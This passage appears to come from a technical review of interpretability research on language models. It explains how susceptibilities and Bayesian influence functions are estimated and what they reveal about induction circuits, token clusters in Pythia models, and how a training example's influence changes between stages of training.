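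The mathematics does not guarantee such a match. The decomposition makes the directions perpendicular, but two circuits may share heads and respond to overlapping data. The strongest term may also reflect variation that all tokens share. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) remove this shared variation before looking for finer distinctions.

Elliott and Murfet describe a result that gives some theoretical support for expecting simple patterns. It concerns noisy Turing machines, which are idealised computers that make random errors. If a machine has a controller and two subroutines that handle different symbols, at most two terms describe how each subroutine's components respond to the other's symbols. The program's modular design therefore produces a simple pattern in the matrix. A trained transformer may not divide its work so neatly.

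Gordon and colleagues suggest how patterns in text could produce patterns in the matrix. Their explanation uses a hypothetical table that gives the true probability of every next token after every context. A singular value decomposition of this table gives "modes", each pairing a kind of context with a kind of continuation. In a simplified language where a full stop can precede either a capitalised word or a new line, one mode is the average of the two continuations and another is the contrast between them.

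They show that a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to pairs of these context and continuation patterns, minus a constant. The weights depend only on the data, so two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. But two tokens can also have similar susceptibilities because the model has not learned the pattern that distinguishes them. Computing the modes of ordinary text would require the true probabilities, which are unknown, so researchers have to infer the modes from groups of tokens with similar responses.

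The matrix also gives the first-order effect of any small change in the data on every observable. Wang and Murfet invert it to choose data that should produce a desired change in the observables.

### Estimating susceptibilities

The basic procedure for one component is:

1. Start at the checkpoint, freeze the weights outside the component, and draw settings of its own weights by SGLD.
2. At each draw, record the increase in overall loss, φ, and the difference between the loss on each chosen token and the overall loss, Δ.
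3. For each token, calculate −[mean(φ · Δ) − mean(φ) · mean(Δ)].

The same draws can be used for every token, so adding a token only requires computing the model's predictions for it at each draw. New chains are needed for each additional component.

The procedure differs from the strict definition in how it treats frozen weights. The definition compares the component's posterior with that of the whole network, so it contains the ratio of their normalizing constants. This ratio is hard to compute, and *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) omits it, as Baker and colleagues had done. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, call the result the renormalized susceptibility. In their version, the two means that involve φ come from draws in which only the component's weights vary, while mean(Δ) comes from draws in which all weights vary.

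The missing ratio multiplies all of a component's values by the same constant. Leaving it out affects comparisons of raw size between heads, but not comparisons between tokens for one head. Researchers often rescale each column of the matrix to the same spread, which removes the constant but also removes any information about which head responds more strongly overall.

A covariance is harder to estimate than an average. In the worked example, 100 independent draws would typically give an error of about 37% in the susceptibility, compared with 14% in the LLC estimate. Successive SGLD draws resemble one another, so a chain of 100 would usually give a larger error. The susceptibility is also more sensitive to the localization strength γ. Setting γ = 100 in the example halves the LLC estimate but quarters the susceptibility.

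Another difficulty is that the definition uses L, the loss on the full data distribution, but researchers can only compute the average loss on a sample of n examples. Elliott and Murfet prove that, under technical conditions, the difference between the renormalized susceptibility and its estimate from the sample goes to zero as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero. The usual choice of β = 1/log n satisfies both requirements. Under one more condition, the estimate is also asymptotically unbiased, meaning its average error goes to zero in the same limit.

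This theorem justifies replacing the full distribution with a large sample, but it leaves two gaps. First, it shows only that the absolute error vanishes. The susceptibility can shrink to zero in the same limit, as in the worked example, where it equals −1/(nβ)², so the percentage error may not be small. Second, the theorem assumes exact draws from the posterior, and Elliott and Murfet explicitly leave aside the bias that SGLD adds. Wang and colleagues, who used susceptibilities to reweight data for a reward model, list this bias and the unknown error for finite n among the limitations of their results.

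The theorem also doesn't help if the draws are as far from the checkpoint as those Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B, because the covariance would then describe a damaged model.

### Limits of the definition

A susceptibility measures how a chosen observable responds to a chosen change in the data, so a different choice of either can lead to a different conclusion. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty sites. Every grid had a connected path of filled sites from bottom to top, but sites were otherwise filled at random, with a probability that varied between grids from 0.35 to 0.6.

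The researchers first measured how the average loss responded to a small change in the filling probability. The susceptibility was negative for filling probabilities below about 0.475, the middle of the range, and positive above it, and it shrank towards zero during training. They interpret this as the model adjusting to the full range of filling probabilities, which isn't specific to connected paths.

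They then kept only the part of the susceptibility that came from the loss at critical sites, which must be filled to complete a path, given the sites the model has already seen. This part was positive at every filling probability. The researchers concluded that the model could learn about paths more easily from sparser grids, and models they retrained on sparser grids did learn faster. The first measurement alone would not have led them to this conclusion, because predictions at other sites dominated the loss.

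Hitchcock and colleagues could isolate the critical sites because they knew the rule that every grid followed. If a language model's probe data contain no text where a value affects the model's predictions, the response matrix may show nothing unusual, even if the value has a clear internal basis.

Each susceptibility is also specific to one checkpoint. Researchers can follow a component's development by repeating the measurement throughout training, but they have to draw new samples and check the sampler again at each checkpoint. As with the Fisher trace, a change in a component's susceptibility between two checkpoints may originate in an earlier layer.

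A susceptibility predicts how the posterior around the checkpoint would shift if the data changed now. It does not describe the path that training took, and different data from the start might have led to another solution. For example, posterior draws around a finished ridge-regression model from the experiments of Carroll and colleagues would cover small variations of that model. Because localization keeps the draws near the checkpoint, they would be unlikely to include the memorising solution that a shorter list of problems produced.

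For the same reason, a head's strong response to code does not show that code produced the head, any more than a high LLC on code does. Susceptibilities from earlier checkpoints could make one account of how the head developed more plausible than another, but testing that account directly still requires retraining the model.

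## What susceptibilities reveal in language models

Baker and colleagues first measured susceptibilities in the small language model whose LLC curve had five stages. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each. Earlier experiments had identified five of these 16 heads as the induction circuit. In the first layer, two of the five attend to the previous token and one attends to the current token. The other two are induction heads in the second layer. The researchers wanted to see whether the response matrix would distinguish these five heads from the other eleven.

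The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset, which included computer code, patents, court opinions and emails, and estimated how strongly each head of the finished model responded to each token. They then rescaled every head's values to the same spread and applied principal component analysis to each layer separately. To interpret a component, they took the tokens with the most extreme values and counted how many fitted simple patterns, such as the start of a word or a closing bracket. They classified a token as an induction token if it completed a repeated pair, like the second B in "A B … A B", and B generally follows A no more than 5% of the time.

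| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Main contrast between tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction tokens and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All heads alike |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction tokens against word endings | Induction circuit against the rest |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against a mix of other tokens | Partly the heads that predict closing brackets |

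### Why the circuit appears in a small component

The first component is nearly the same for every head, so it describes how the heads respond in common. Its share of the variance implies that the responses of two heads in the same layer have an average correlation of about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the second. Because this shared response can't distinguish heads, any sign of specialisation has to be in the small remaining variance, of which the second component explains about 39% in the first layer and 45% in the second.

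For example, an induction head might have a value of 0.9 on an induction token and 1.1 on a word ending, while another head has 1.1 and 0.9. All four values are close to the common value of 1, and only the difference of 0.2 on each token distinguishes the heads.

Baker and colleagues think the first component reflects the model's ability to divide text into words, because word starts and word endings are at opposite ends of it. A less interesting possibility is that damage to almost any head raises the loss more on some kinds of token than on others, which would also produce a response common to all heads.

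The second component's small share of the variance is therefore no reason to dismiss it, but sampling error can distort a small component more easily than a large one. Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten different samples of tokens and got similar results each time. They varied the tokens but not the SGLD draws, so an error in the draws could have affected all ten results.

Three more models, trained from different random starting weights, provide better evidence. Different heads formed the induction circuit in each model, yet the second component had positive values on the circuit's heads in all four. The eight heads in a layer can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so getting the right division in both layers of four models is very unlikely to be a coincidence, even if some divisions are more likely than others.

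However, the clean division depends on analysing each layer separately. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) analysed both layers together, and the second component was mostly positive in the first layer and mostly negative in the second. Within each layer the circuit's heads still had the most positive values, but someone who didn't know the circuit would probably have noticed only a difference between layers.

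Baker and colleagues also ran a version of the analysis on each head's response to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints. One component set apart the multigram heads. Another was strong on the two induction heads, but also on several heads outside the circuit. No single component contained the whole circuit. The response matrix thus agrees with a circuit researchers had already found, but it is less clear that they could have found it from the matrix alone.

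The third component is harder to interpret. Five heads had positive values on it, and earlier ablations had linked three of them to predicting closing brackets. Baker and colleagues say this match is less clear than the one for induction.

### Comparison with loss and ablation

Baker and colleagues found very small correlations between each token's susceptibility and the loss on that token, and between its susceptibility and the change in its loss when they ablated the head. This suggests that susceptibilities provide information that these simpler measurements don't.

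The paper concludes that susceptibilities contain information the other measures lack. Pure noise would also have a low correlation with them, so this conclusion depends on the other evidence, especially the recurrence of the induction circuit in four models.

Comparing susceptibilities with ablations also gives a reason not to read too much into the signs of susceptibilities. In one passage of legal text, a multigram head had positive susceptibilities on repeated sequences, which Baker and colleagues call suppression. If the head made these continuations less likely, ablating it should have made them easier to predict, but the ablation results for this passage had no visible pattern on repeated sequences. Other heads may have compensated for the missing one, which is a known problem with ablation, but the example still doesn't support the idea that the head makes repetition less likely.

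Another check tested whether a head's response to a dataset is the average of its responses to individual tokens. If it is, then with the 10% mixtures that Baker and colleagues used, plotting the token averages against the directly estimated dataset responses should give a slope of 10. The measured slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

Researchers can trace an attention head's response to a dataset back to particular tokens. One previous-token head had an unusually negative response to code, and spaces accounted for much of it. The head's average susceptibility to a space was −1.89, compared with −1.49 for another head in the same layer. The code sample also contained about 43,000 spaces. The head did not stand out on a sample from Hacker News, a technology forum, which contained about 16,000.

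A head's response to a token evidently also depends on the token's context. One head had positive susceptibilities to the token "to" in ordinary English and negative ones where "to" was part of a LaTeX command for an arrow.

All these results rely on SGLD, and Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation. With their step size of 0.001 and γ of 300, the noise and the pull towards the checkpoint would alone spread each weight by about 0.06. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that noise of about 0.04 was enough to take every tested chain out of the region where predictions held. The small model may have larger weights and so tolerate larger changes, but confirming this would require measuring its predictions along the chains.

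### How the responses develop

Wang and colleagues followed the same model through training. They treated each token's 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, as the coordinates of a point, and plotted 260,000 tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. They made the plots with UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points in a few dimensions so that linked points stay close together.

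At step 900, the map was long and thin, with different kinds of token mixed together. By step 9,000, word starts had moved towards one end and word endings towards the other, and a group of spacing tokens (spaces, tabs and line breaks) had separated from the rest. The induction tokens were still scattered. By step 17,500, they had gathered along one side, and the map had become thicker. By the end of training, the spacing tokens had rejoined the main body.

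This order agrees with the stages in the LLC curve, which place most of the induction circuit's development between steps 6,500 and 17,000. The agreement is partly due to the choice of checkpoints, which Wang and colleagues matched to the ends of those stages. Four maps also can't show when a change happened more precisely than the interval between two consecutive maps.

UMAP doesn't preserve distances between far-apart groups, and it tends to make all regions look equally dense. If it links each point to too few neighbours, it can also split a continuous cloud into clusters that don't exist. Wang and colleagues therefore redrew the maps with settings ranging from 15 neighbours to the equivalent of 8,000, and ignored any feature that didn't appear every time. This protects against the effects of one setting but not against distortions that all UMAP maps share, such as an unreliable overall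 shape.

The main changes also appear in measurements that don't involve UMAP. Using about 2 million tokens, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's susceptibilities over all tokens of one kind and plotted these averages throughout training. The averages for spacing tokens began to fall around step 1,000. Those for induction tokens began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and rose quickly from shortly before step 10,000. The slow start is consistent with the earlier finding that the circuit's heads began to pass information to one another before the model's behaviour changed.

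The thickening of the map also appears directly in the variance among induction tokens, where the second principal component's share grew from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500. So the separation of induction tokens was a real change in how the heads responded.

### The spacing fin

At the end of training, many spacing tokens formed a protrusion from the map, which Wang and colleagues named the "spacing fin". The tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, typically a space after a run of spaces. The runs get longer towards the outer edge, and the longest contained 665 tokens. Nobody had previously noticed any structure in the model for handling such runs. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to count spacing tokens, perhaps using many heads, but they can't yet explain how.

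Direct measurements support part of this. The heads' average responses changed steadily as the number of preceding spacing tokens increased, so the heads respond differently to longer runs. This does not establish that they count, because the next token after a long run of spaces is very likely to be another space, and a head could respond to that predictability without keeping a count. An ablation experiment, or a comparison of runs that differ in length but are equally predictable, could help decide between these explanations.

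The fin is also less visible with other methods. In a plot of the first three principal components, its tokens blend into a dense group of other spacing tokens. Wang and colleagues infer that the information separating the fin from this group is in the smaller components, which UMAP uses and the plot leaves out.

All four models had the fin by the end of training, but its tokens separated from the main body early in training in only two of them. Models can develop similar structures in different ways, so the timing or order of events found in one training run may not apply to another.

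In other respects the four models were very similar. The same kinds of token ended up in similar parts of the map, although different heads were responsible. But the models had the same architecture, training data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. The similarity therefore shows that the pattern doesn't depend on one particular starting point, but it can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture or the tokenizer.

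The tokenizer probably matters a lot here. It had only 5,000 tokens and often represented long gaps in code as many separate spaces. The Pythia models use a tokenizer in which one token can stand for up to 24 spaces, so tracking long runs of spaces would help them much less.

### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a clustering algorithm. They studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and measured the responses of 32 components to 780,000 tokens. After rescaling the values for each component, they subtracted each token's average across components. This removed the common response that had dominated the analysis of the smaller model. They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens.

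A good cluster has strong links inside it and weak links to everything else. Gordon and colleagues measured this by conductance:

conductance = weight of links leaving the group ÷ total weight of links attached to its tokens.

If the links attached to a group's tokens have a total weight of 1,000, and 50 of that weight is in links that lead outside the group, the conductance is 0.05. Groups chosen at random have a conductance close to 1.

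The algorithm works in four steps:

1. Start a random walk at one token, with a probability of 0.001 at each step of jumping back to the start.
2. Rank the other tokens by how often the walk would visit them.
3. Cut the ranking at the point that gives the group with the lowest conductance.
4. Remove that group and start again from another token.

It rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens, as well as groups that contain nearly everything the walk reached, because these are usually pieces of one large, dense mass.

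This procedure found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each. Together they contain at most 64% of the sampled tokens. A language model suggested a label for each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters, and in most of them a single theme fitted more than 90% of the tokens.

Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics are in different clusters, as are opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the letters h, u and y as variables after a multiplication sign. Most of the examples concern grammar, punctuation, code or mathematical notation. A few are based more on meaning, such as a cluster of months and seasons.

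Gordon and colleagues also describe networks of related clusters. In HTML, separate clusters correspond to a tag's opening bracket, name, attributes, and closing symbols. These clusters mostly reflect the page's form rather than its content.

To test whether the clusters depended on the loss landscape, the researchers repeated the analysis with random Gaussian noise around the trained weights instead of draws from the localized posterior. They still found 288 clusters, but these were smaller on average, contained less varied tokens, and did not separate opening from closing quotation marks. The posterior therefore adds information, although noise alone recovers much of the structure. The comparison also shows that the posterior draws reflected more than the pull towards the checkpoint, but it does not show that they stayed where the model's predictions held.

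### Larger models

The algorithm generally found fewer clusters in larger Pythia models: 358 with 31 million weights, 254 with 70 million, 311 with 160 million, 241 with 410 million and 249 with 1.4 billion. Larger models are unlikely to have learned fewer patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to many more patterns may blur cluster boundaries. Ji and colleagues' results for Pythia-1B make the sampling explanation quite plausible.

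There is some evidence that tokens the smallest model, Pythia-14M, treats alike tend to stay close together in the larger models. Gordon and colleagues calculated the conductance of the token groups from Pythia-14M using the larger models' responses, and it was well below 1 in every model.

Cost is another obstacle to studying development at this scale. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to measure the attention heads of Pythia-1.4B at a single checkpoint. At that price, measuring it at 29 checkpoints, the number they used for the small model, would cost about $145,000.

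### What the unmatched half might mean

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with the results of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying the internal signals of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a signal from a few "features" in a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a closing bracket in code. No suitable autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so the team used features from three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer.

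A cluster counted as matched if one feature was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. "Unusually active" meant roughly in the top tenth of that feature's activity within a window of 60 tokens. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Nearly all matched features were unusually active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

The two methods use different information, so this overlap is encouraging. But the 50.8% match rate is hard to judge without knowing how often other groups of tokens would match. Many clusters contain only occurrences of a single token, such as commas in a particular setting, and a feature that responds to every comma could match such a cluster without capturing the setting. The match rate for random groups of occurrences of the same token would be a useful comparison.

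The other 251 clusters may be unmatched because Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M learned somewhat different things, or because the right feature is in a layer that the researchers did not examine. A cluster may also correspond to a combination of features, none of which is active often enough to pass the 80% rule. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because each token belongs to at most one cluster but usually activates several features.

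The timing also differs. A susceptibility concerns how the model predicts a token from the preceding text, whereas the comparison used features recorded at the token itself, after the model had read it. Structure that helps predict a closing bracket need not produce a feature that is active once the bracket has appeared.

Some unmatched clusters may reflect structure that sparse autoencoders miss, which would make susceptibilities more valuable. Others may be artifacts of the sampling or the clustering. The match rate can't distinguish between these cases. To tell them apart, researchers could choose some unmatched clusters, find the components that respond to them most distinctively, and test whether ablating those components affects predictions as expected from the clusters.

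The comparison also checks only whether the clusters match autoencoder features, not the reverse. The autoencoders had tens of thousands of features, most of which can't correspond to any of the 510 clusters, so the result doesn't mean that susceptibilities recover half of what sparse autoencoders find.

### Networks trained on physical data

Nobody has a complete description of the patterns in ordinary text, so it is hard to say what a language model's response matrix should contain. Hitchcock and colleagues avoided this problem by studying networks trained on data from simulated physical systems whose rules they knew.

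One of their networks predicted the motion of identical balls in a two-dimensional box. The balls fell under gravity and repelled each other when they overlapped. The network processed each ball separately, and only the attention heads could carry information from one ball to another, so the researchers knew in advance that the heads had to help predict collisions between balls.

They needed a way to shift the data towards states with more collisions, so they reweighted the distribution:

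qₕ(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(h · ψ(x)),

where ψ(x) is the total force of all collisions in state x. With h = 0.1, a state with a total force of 10 gains a factor of about 2.7 relative to a state with no collisions.

They then measured how the loss responded when only the weights of the attention heads could vary. Early in training the susceptibility was positive, which means more collisions would have raised the average loss. Later it quickly became negative, just as the network's errors on colliding balls fell sharply. The researchers conclude that the heads had become suited to handling collisions.

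When all the weights could vary, the susceptibility stayed flat despite the change. The choice of component therefore matters. This makes less familiar capabilities harder to study, since researchers may not know which component to examine.

The experiment is a good check because the researchers had a reason, independent of susceptibilities, to expect the attention heads to matter. But it is a fairly easy test. They treated all the heads as one component, so the result doesn't show that susceptibilities could identify a particular head. They could also tell when the change happened from the error on colliding balls alone.

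They went further with their other system, the network that learned grids with a connected path, and used susceptibilities to predict that sparser training grids would speed up learning. To measure how well each retrained network had learned about paths, they had it generate grids and recorded the height of the tallest connected group of filled sites. This height rose faster when the training mixture was weighted towards sparser grids and more slowly when it was weighted towards denser ones.

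They also checked whether simpler measurements would have given the same prediction. The loss and the size of its gradient did not point to sparser grids as clearly. A measure of how well the gradient for each kind of grid agreed with the gradient at critical sites came closer, so susceptibilities may not be the only way to make such predictions.

Both systems were synthetic, and the researchers did not systematically test how the sampler's settings affected their results. However, they chose those settings by checking the sampler's stability, without using the susceptibilities, so they are less likely to have tuned them to get the result they wanted.

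### Association and cause

The evidence about when structure forms in the language models is strongest for the induction circuit, where the changes in the heads' responses agree with earlier measurements of attention and behaviour. Gordon and colleagues measured Pythia-14M only after training, so there is no evidence about when its 510 clusters formed.

The evidence about which data produced the structure is weaker. These studies associate kinds of tokens with groups of components but, like the refined LLCs, do not establish which data the components formed from. The grid experiment did change the training data, but it showed an effect on how fast a network learned, not on which internal structure formed.

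Most of the patterns are also local, meaning a reader could recognise them from a few words of nearby text. A value might affect a model's answers to a medical question, a request for code and a moral dilemma, which share few tokens or grammatical patterns. The responses in these cases would cluster only if the same components handled them similarly, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

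## How a training example's influence changes between stages

Whereas a susceptibility links a kind of data to a part of the model, the influence function, an older statistical tool, links one training example to one prediction. It estimates how the loss on a query (any example chosen for study) would change if the training example had slightly more or less weight. Researchers usually calculate it for the finished model, but an example that lowers the query's loss early in training may raise it later.

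### The classical influence function

Give each training example i a weight βᵢ in the total training loss, normally 1. Changing βᵢ moves the minimum of that loss, which in turn changes the loss on a query j. The classical formula for the rate of change is

influence(i, j) = −gⱼᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ,

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two examples' losses at the trained weights and H is the Hessian of the total loss. The inverse Hessian converts the pull of example i into a movement of the weights, which is smaller in steeper directions. A negative influence means that more weight on i lowers the loss on j, so i helps.

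Suppose a model has one weight, w, which estimates the mean of ten measurements, and that mean is 5. The loss on a measurement y is (w − y)²/2, so H, the second derivative of the total loss, is 10. At w = 5, the gradients for a training measurement of 8 and a query of 6 are −3 and −1, and the influence is −0.3. Removing the training measurement lowers its coefficient in the total loss from 1 to 0, so the formula predicts that the query's loss will rise by 0.3. The actual rise is 0.39, because w falls to 4.67, the mean of the other nine measurements.

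If the model uses the sum of two weights, u + v, in place of w, its predictions are the same but H has no inverse. Infinitely many pairs of weights add up to 5, so there is no unique answer for how each weight would move. Singular models in general have this problem.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. It works well in this example, but in a large network the result can depend heavily on the constant. Without damping, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 counts 1,000 times as much as one with a curvature of 1, if the gradients are equal. A damping constant of 0.01 reduces that ratio to about 92, and a constant of 0.1 reduces it to about 11. Ji and colleagues found no gap between the curvatures of constrained and free directions in Pythia-1B, so there may be no natural value for the constant.

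The classical derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum for each choice of example weights. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) points out that this assumption fails for neural networks, although a local version of the argument still holds. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested image classifiers and smaller networks, and found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

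The Hessian's size is also a problem. For a model with 14 million weights, the matrix has almost 200 trillion entries. A leading approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a product of much smaller matrices. This makes the calculation feasible but introduces errors that more data cannot remove.

### The Bayesian version

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by asking how the average loss on the query would change under the localized posterior. By the same derivation as for susceptibilities, the answer is a negative covariance:

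BIF(i, j) = −Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ],

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples. If draws of the weights that do badly on one example also tend to do badly on the other, the BIF is negative, and more weight on either would help with both.

In the measurement example, with β = 1 and no localization, the posterior is normal with mean 5 and variance 1/10, and the BIF is −0.305. The classical formula gives −0.3, and the remaining −0.005 comes from the curvature of the two losses. Replacing w with u + v hardly changes the BIF if localization is weak, because both losses depend only on the sum.

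Kreer and colleagues show that when the posterior is roughly normal, the main term of the localized BIF is the damped classical formula, with the localization strength γ as the damping constant. The BIF therefore captures features of the loss landscape that the classical formula misses, but researchers still have to choose γ.

The BIF differs from the susceptibilities of Baker and colleagues mainly in its observable. The BIF uses the loss on one example while all or most of the weights vary, whereas a susceptibility uses the overall loss while one component's weights vary. The BIF therefore shows which examples the model would learn together but not which component is responsible. The two also change the data in slightly different ways. A susceptibility gives a token more weight at the expense of the rest of the data, whereas the BIF adds weight to one example and leaves the others alone.

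The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is based on a covariance, which is symmetric, so the BIF of a French sentence on its English translation is the same as that of the translation on the French sentence. The BIF therefore can't show which of the two sentences the model learned their shared meaning from.

### Tests against retraining

Kreer and colleagues, several of them from Timaeus, tested the BIF on an image classifier with about 2 million weights. They trained 100 new networks on random subsets of the images. They predicted each network's losses on 10,000 test images by adding up the influence scores of the images in its subset. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses is called the linear datamodelling score.

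The BIF did about as well as EK-FAC. It was slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both did better than two methods that need less compute. One of these, gradient similarity, multiplies the two gradients together and ignores curvature. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF on this small network.

When Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with other random seeds, scores varied substantially, although the scores of the different methods rose and fell together. They conclude that either the score is an unreliable test or influence functions do not fully capture what happens when an example is removed. Their formula for the score also compares test images within each retrained network, so a method could score higher by predicting which images are hard regardless of the training subset.

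The results were worse for language models. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. The BIF scored 0.11, even with the best settings from a wide search over sampler settings, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for gradient similarity. They attribute the gap to poor sampling and expect to close it.

The BIF's clearest advantage is its efficiency in large models. EK-FAC has to fit its approximation first, which took 41 gibibytes of disk space for a model with 2.8 billion weights. The BIF has no such step, and for the largest models tested it was about 100 times faster at relating 400 training sequences to 18 queries. It also gives the influence of every token on every other token from the same draws. EK-FAC becomes more efficient when its fit is reused across enough queries. Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute,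 so the comparison covers speed but not accuracy.

One disagreement between the methods suggests that influence may depend on how finely a model distinguishes its inputs. For a picture of a lemon, some pictures of oranges were helpful according to the BIF but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both results may be right, because oranges help a network recognise fruit but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. Since networks often learn broad categories before narrow ones, an example's influence might change sign during training.

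### Why influence might peak at a transition

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derive such changes from the idea of a Bayesian phase transition. Suppose the posterior is split between an old region of weights, with probability 1 − p, and a new one, with probability p. The covariance of two losses is then

Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ] = (average covariance within the regions) + p(1 − p) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ,

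where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in average loss between the two regions.

The second term is largest when the regions are equally probable. If the loss in the new region is lower by 2 on example i and by 1 on example j, this term adds 0.5 to the covariance at p = 0.5, but only 0.02 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. The BIF would therefore have a negative peak in the middle of the transition. If the loss on j is instead higher by 1 in the new region, the peak is positive, and i appears harmful. The covariance within the new region can also differ from that in the old one, so the BIF's sign may stay changed after the transition.

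This argument assumes that the samples come from both regions. But Lee and colleagues measure the BIF with samples that localization keeps near one checkpoint, and these may never reach the second region. So the term used to predict a peak in the BIF may not be what causes the measured peak.

### A network that learns a hierarchy

Lee and colleagues first tested the idea on a deep linear network with two layers and 50 hidden neurons. It learned to list the features of eight living things, such as dog, cat, sparrow and pine. Earlier work had shown that such networks first learn to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

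Giving the dog more weight in training improved the network's performance on the sparrow while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but worsened it once the network began to separate mammals from birds. The dog's influence on the cat also changed sign, but later. It was most helpful around epoch 3,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and most harmful around epoch 6,000. The harmful influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the two animals began to separate.

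The researchers checked these curves in two ways. They derived a formula for the influence from the known dynamics of gradient descent, and they retrained the network without the dog and recorded how the other losses differed at every point in training. Both checks gave the same pattern as the BIF. However, the BIF curves they present use the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results, so the match is close partly because of how they chose the settings.

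The damped classical formula also showed the pattern when applied at each checkpoint, so the change in influence is real in this network and does not depend on using a Bayesian measure. But the change does not confirm the explanation based on phase transitions, because the dynamics of gradient descent account for it without a posterior.

### The same example at different times

Which data taught this network that a sparrow is an animal depends on when influence is measured. The dog example helped while the network was learning the first distinction but did harm while it was learning the second. In the finished network, the dog has no influence on the sparrow, because the formula of Lee and colleagues includes the remaining error on the query as a factor, and that error is zero by then.

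The last answer is correct about whether the finished network's loss on the sparrow depends on the dog. It doesn't fully explain how the network learned about animals, because it leaves out how training on the dog helped early on, and a measurement from the middle of training would give the opposite answer. The question of which data a structure formed from therefore has no definite answer unless it specifies a stage of training.

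Some methods add up an example's effects over the whole run, but this can hide how those effects differ between stages. If training on the dog lowers the loss on the sparrow by 0.3 in one stage and raises it by 0.3 in another, the total is zero. Lee and colleagues accept that such a total may correctly describe the overall effect, but it doesn't show either contribution.

The time at which influence is measured can also differ from the time at which the model sees the example. The BIF at step 1,000 can be large for an example that does not appear until step 50,000, because it measures how the model would respond if the example were introduced at step 1,000. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) instead tracked the effect of examples from when the model saw them. Some of the earliest examples kept a significant influence until the end of training, while examples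 from a middle period ended up with less influence than those seen before or after them. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured how far each example moved the weights towards their final values, and found that the kinds of example that had the largest effect changed during training.

### Influence in language models

Lee and colleagues then measured the BIF between tokens in public checkpoints of Pythia-14M. They sorted tokens into classes such as word endings, induction tokens, and opening and closing brackets, based on the classes in Baker and colleagues' work. They then averaged the influence between classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens because they could have inflated the averages.

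The influence of induction tokens on each other began to strengthen around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then weakened. This agrees with work by Tigges and colleagues (2024) on when the induction circuit develops in Pythia models. Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training, then began to harm each other as the model learned to distinguish them.

The average for a class can hide opposite effects, and the change of sign for delimiters as a whole does not hold for every matching pair. When the researchers separated the brackets by shape, the opening and closing forms of square, curly and angle brackets came to help each other later in training, but those of parentheses did not.

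The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the start of induction in detail, so the team trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first, and no two sequences shared any tokens. The losses on repeated tokens in different sequences suddenly became much more correlated as the induction heads formed, but the losses on the first halves, which served as a control, did not.

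This is good evidence that the BIF detects the repetition rule, because the sequences had nothing else in common. But the heads' induction score, a simpler, standard measure of how strongly they copy repeated sequences, began to rise just before the BIF did.

### Does a peak show a lasting effect?

The covariance between two losses can grow because both vary more, even if their correlation stays the same. If the standard deviation of each loss triples, the covariance becomes nine times as large. The losses are likely to vary more during a transition, when small changes to the weights can have large effects on the loss. This could partly explain the peaks in the linear network, because Lee and colleagues used the raw covariance there. It can't explain the changes of sign or the results of retraining.

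For the language models, the team divided the covariance by the product of the two losses' standard deviations, which removes this effect. The resulting correlation describes only how the two losses vary together near one checkpoint, so it does not show that the example changed the model permanently.

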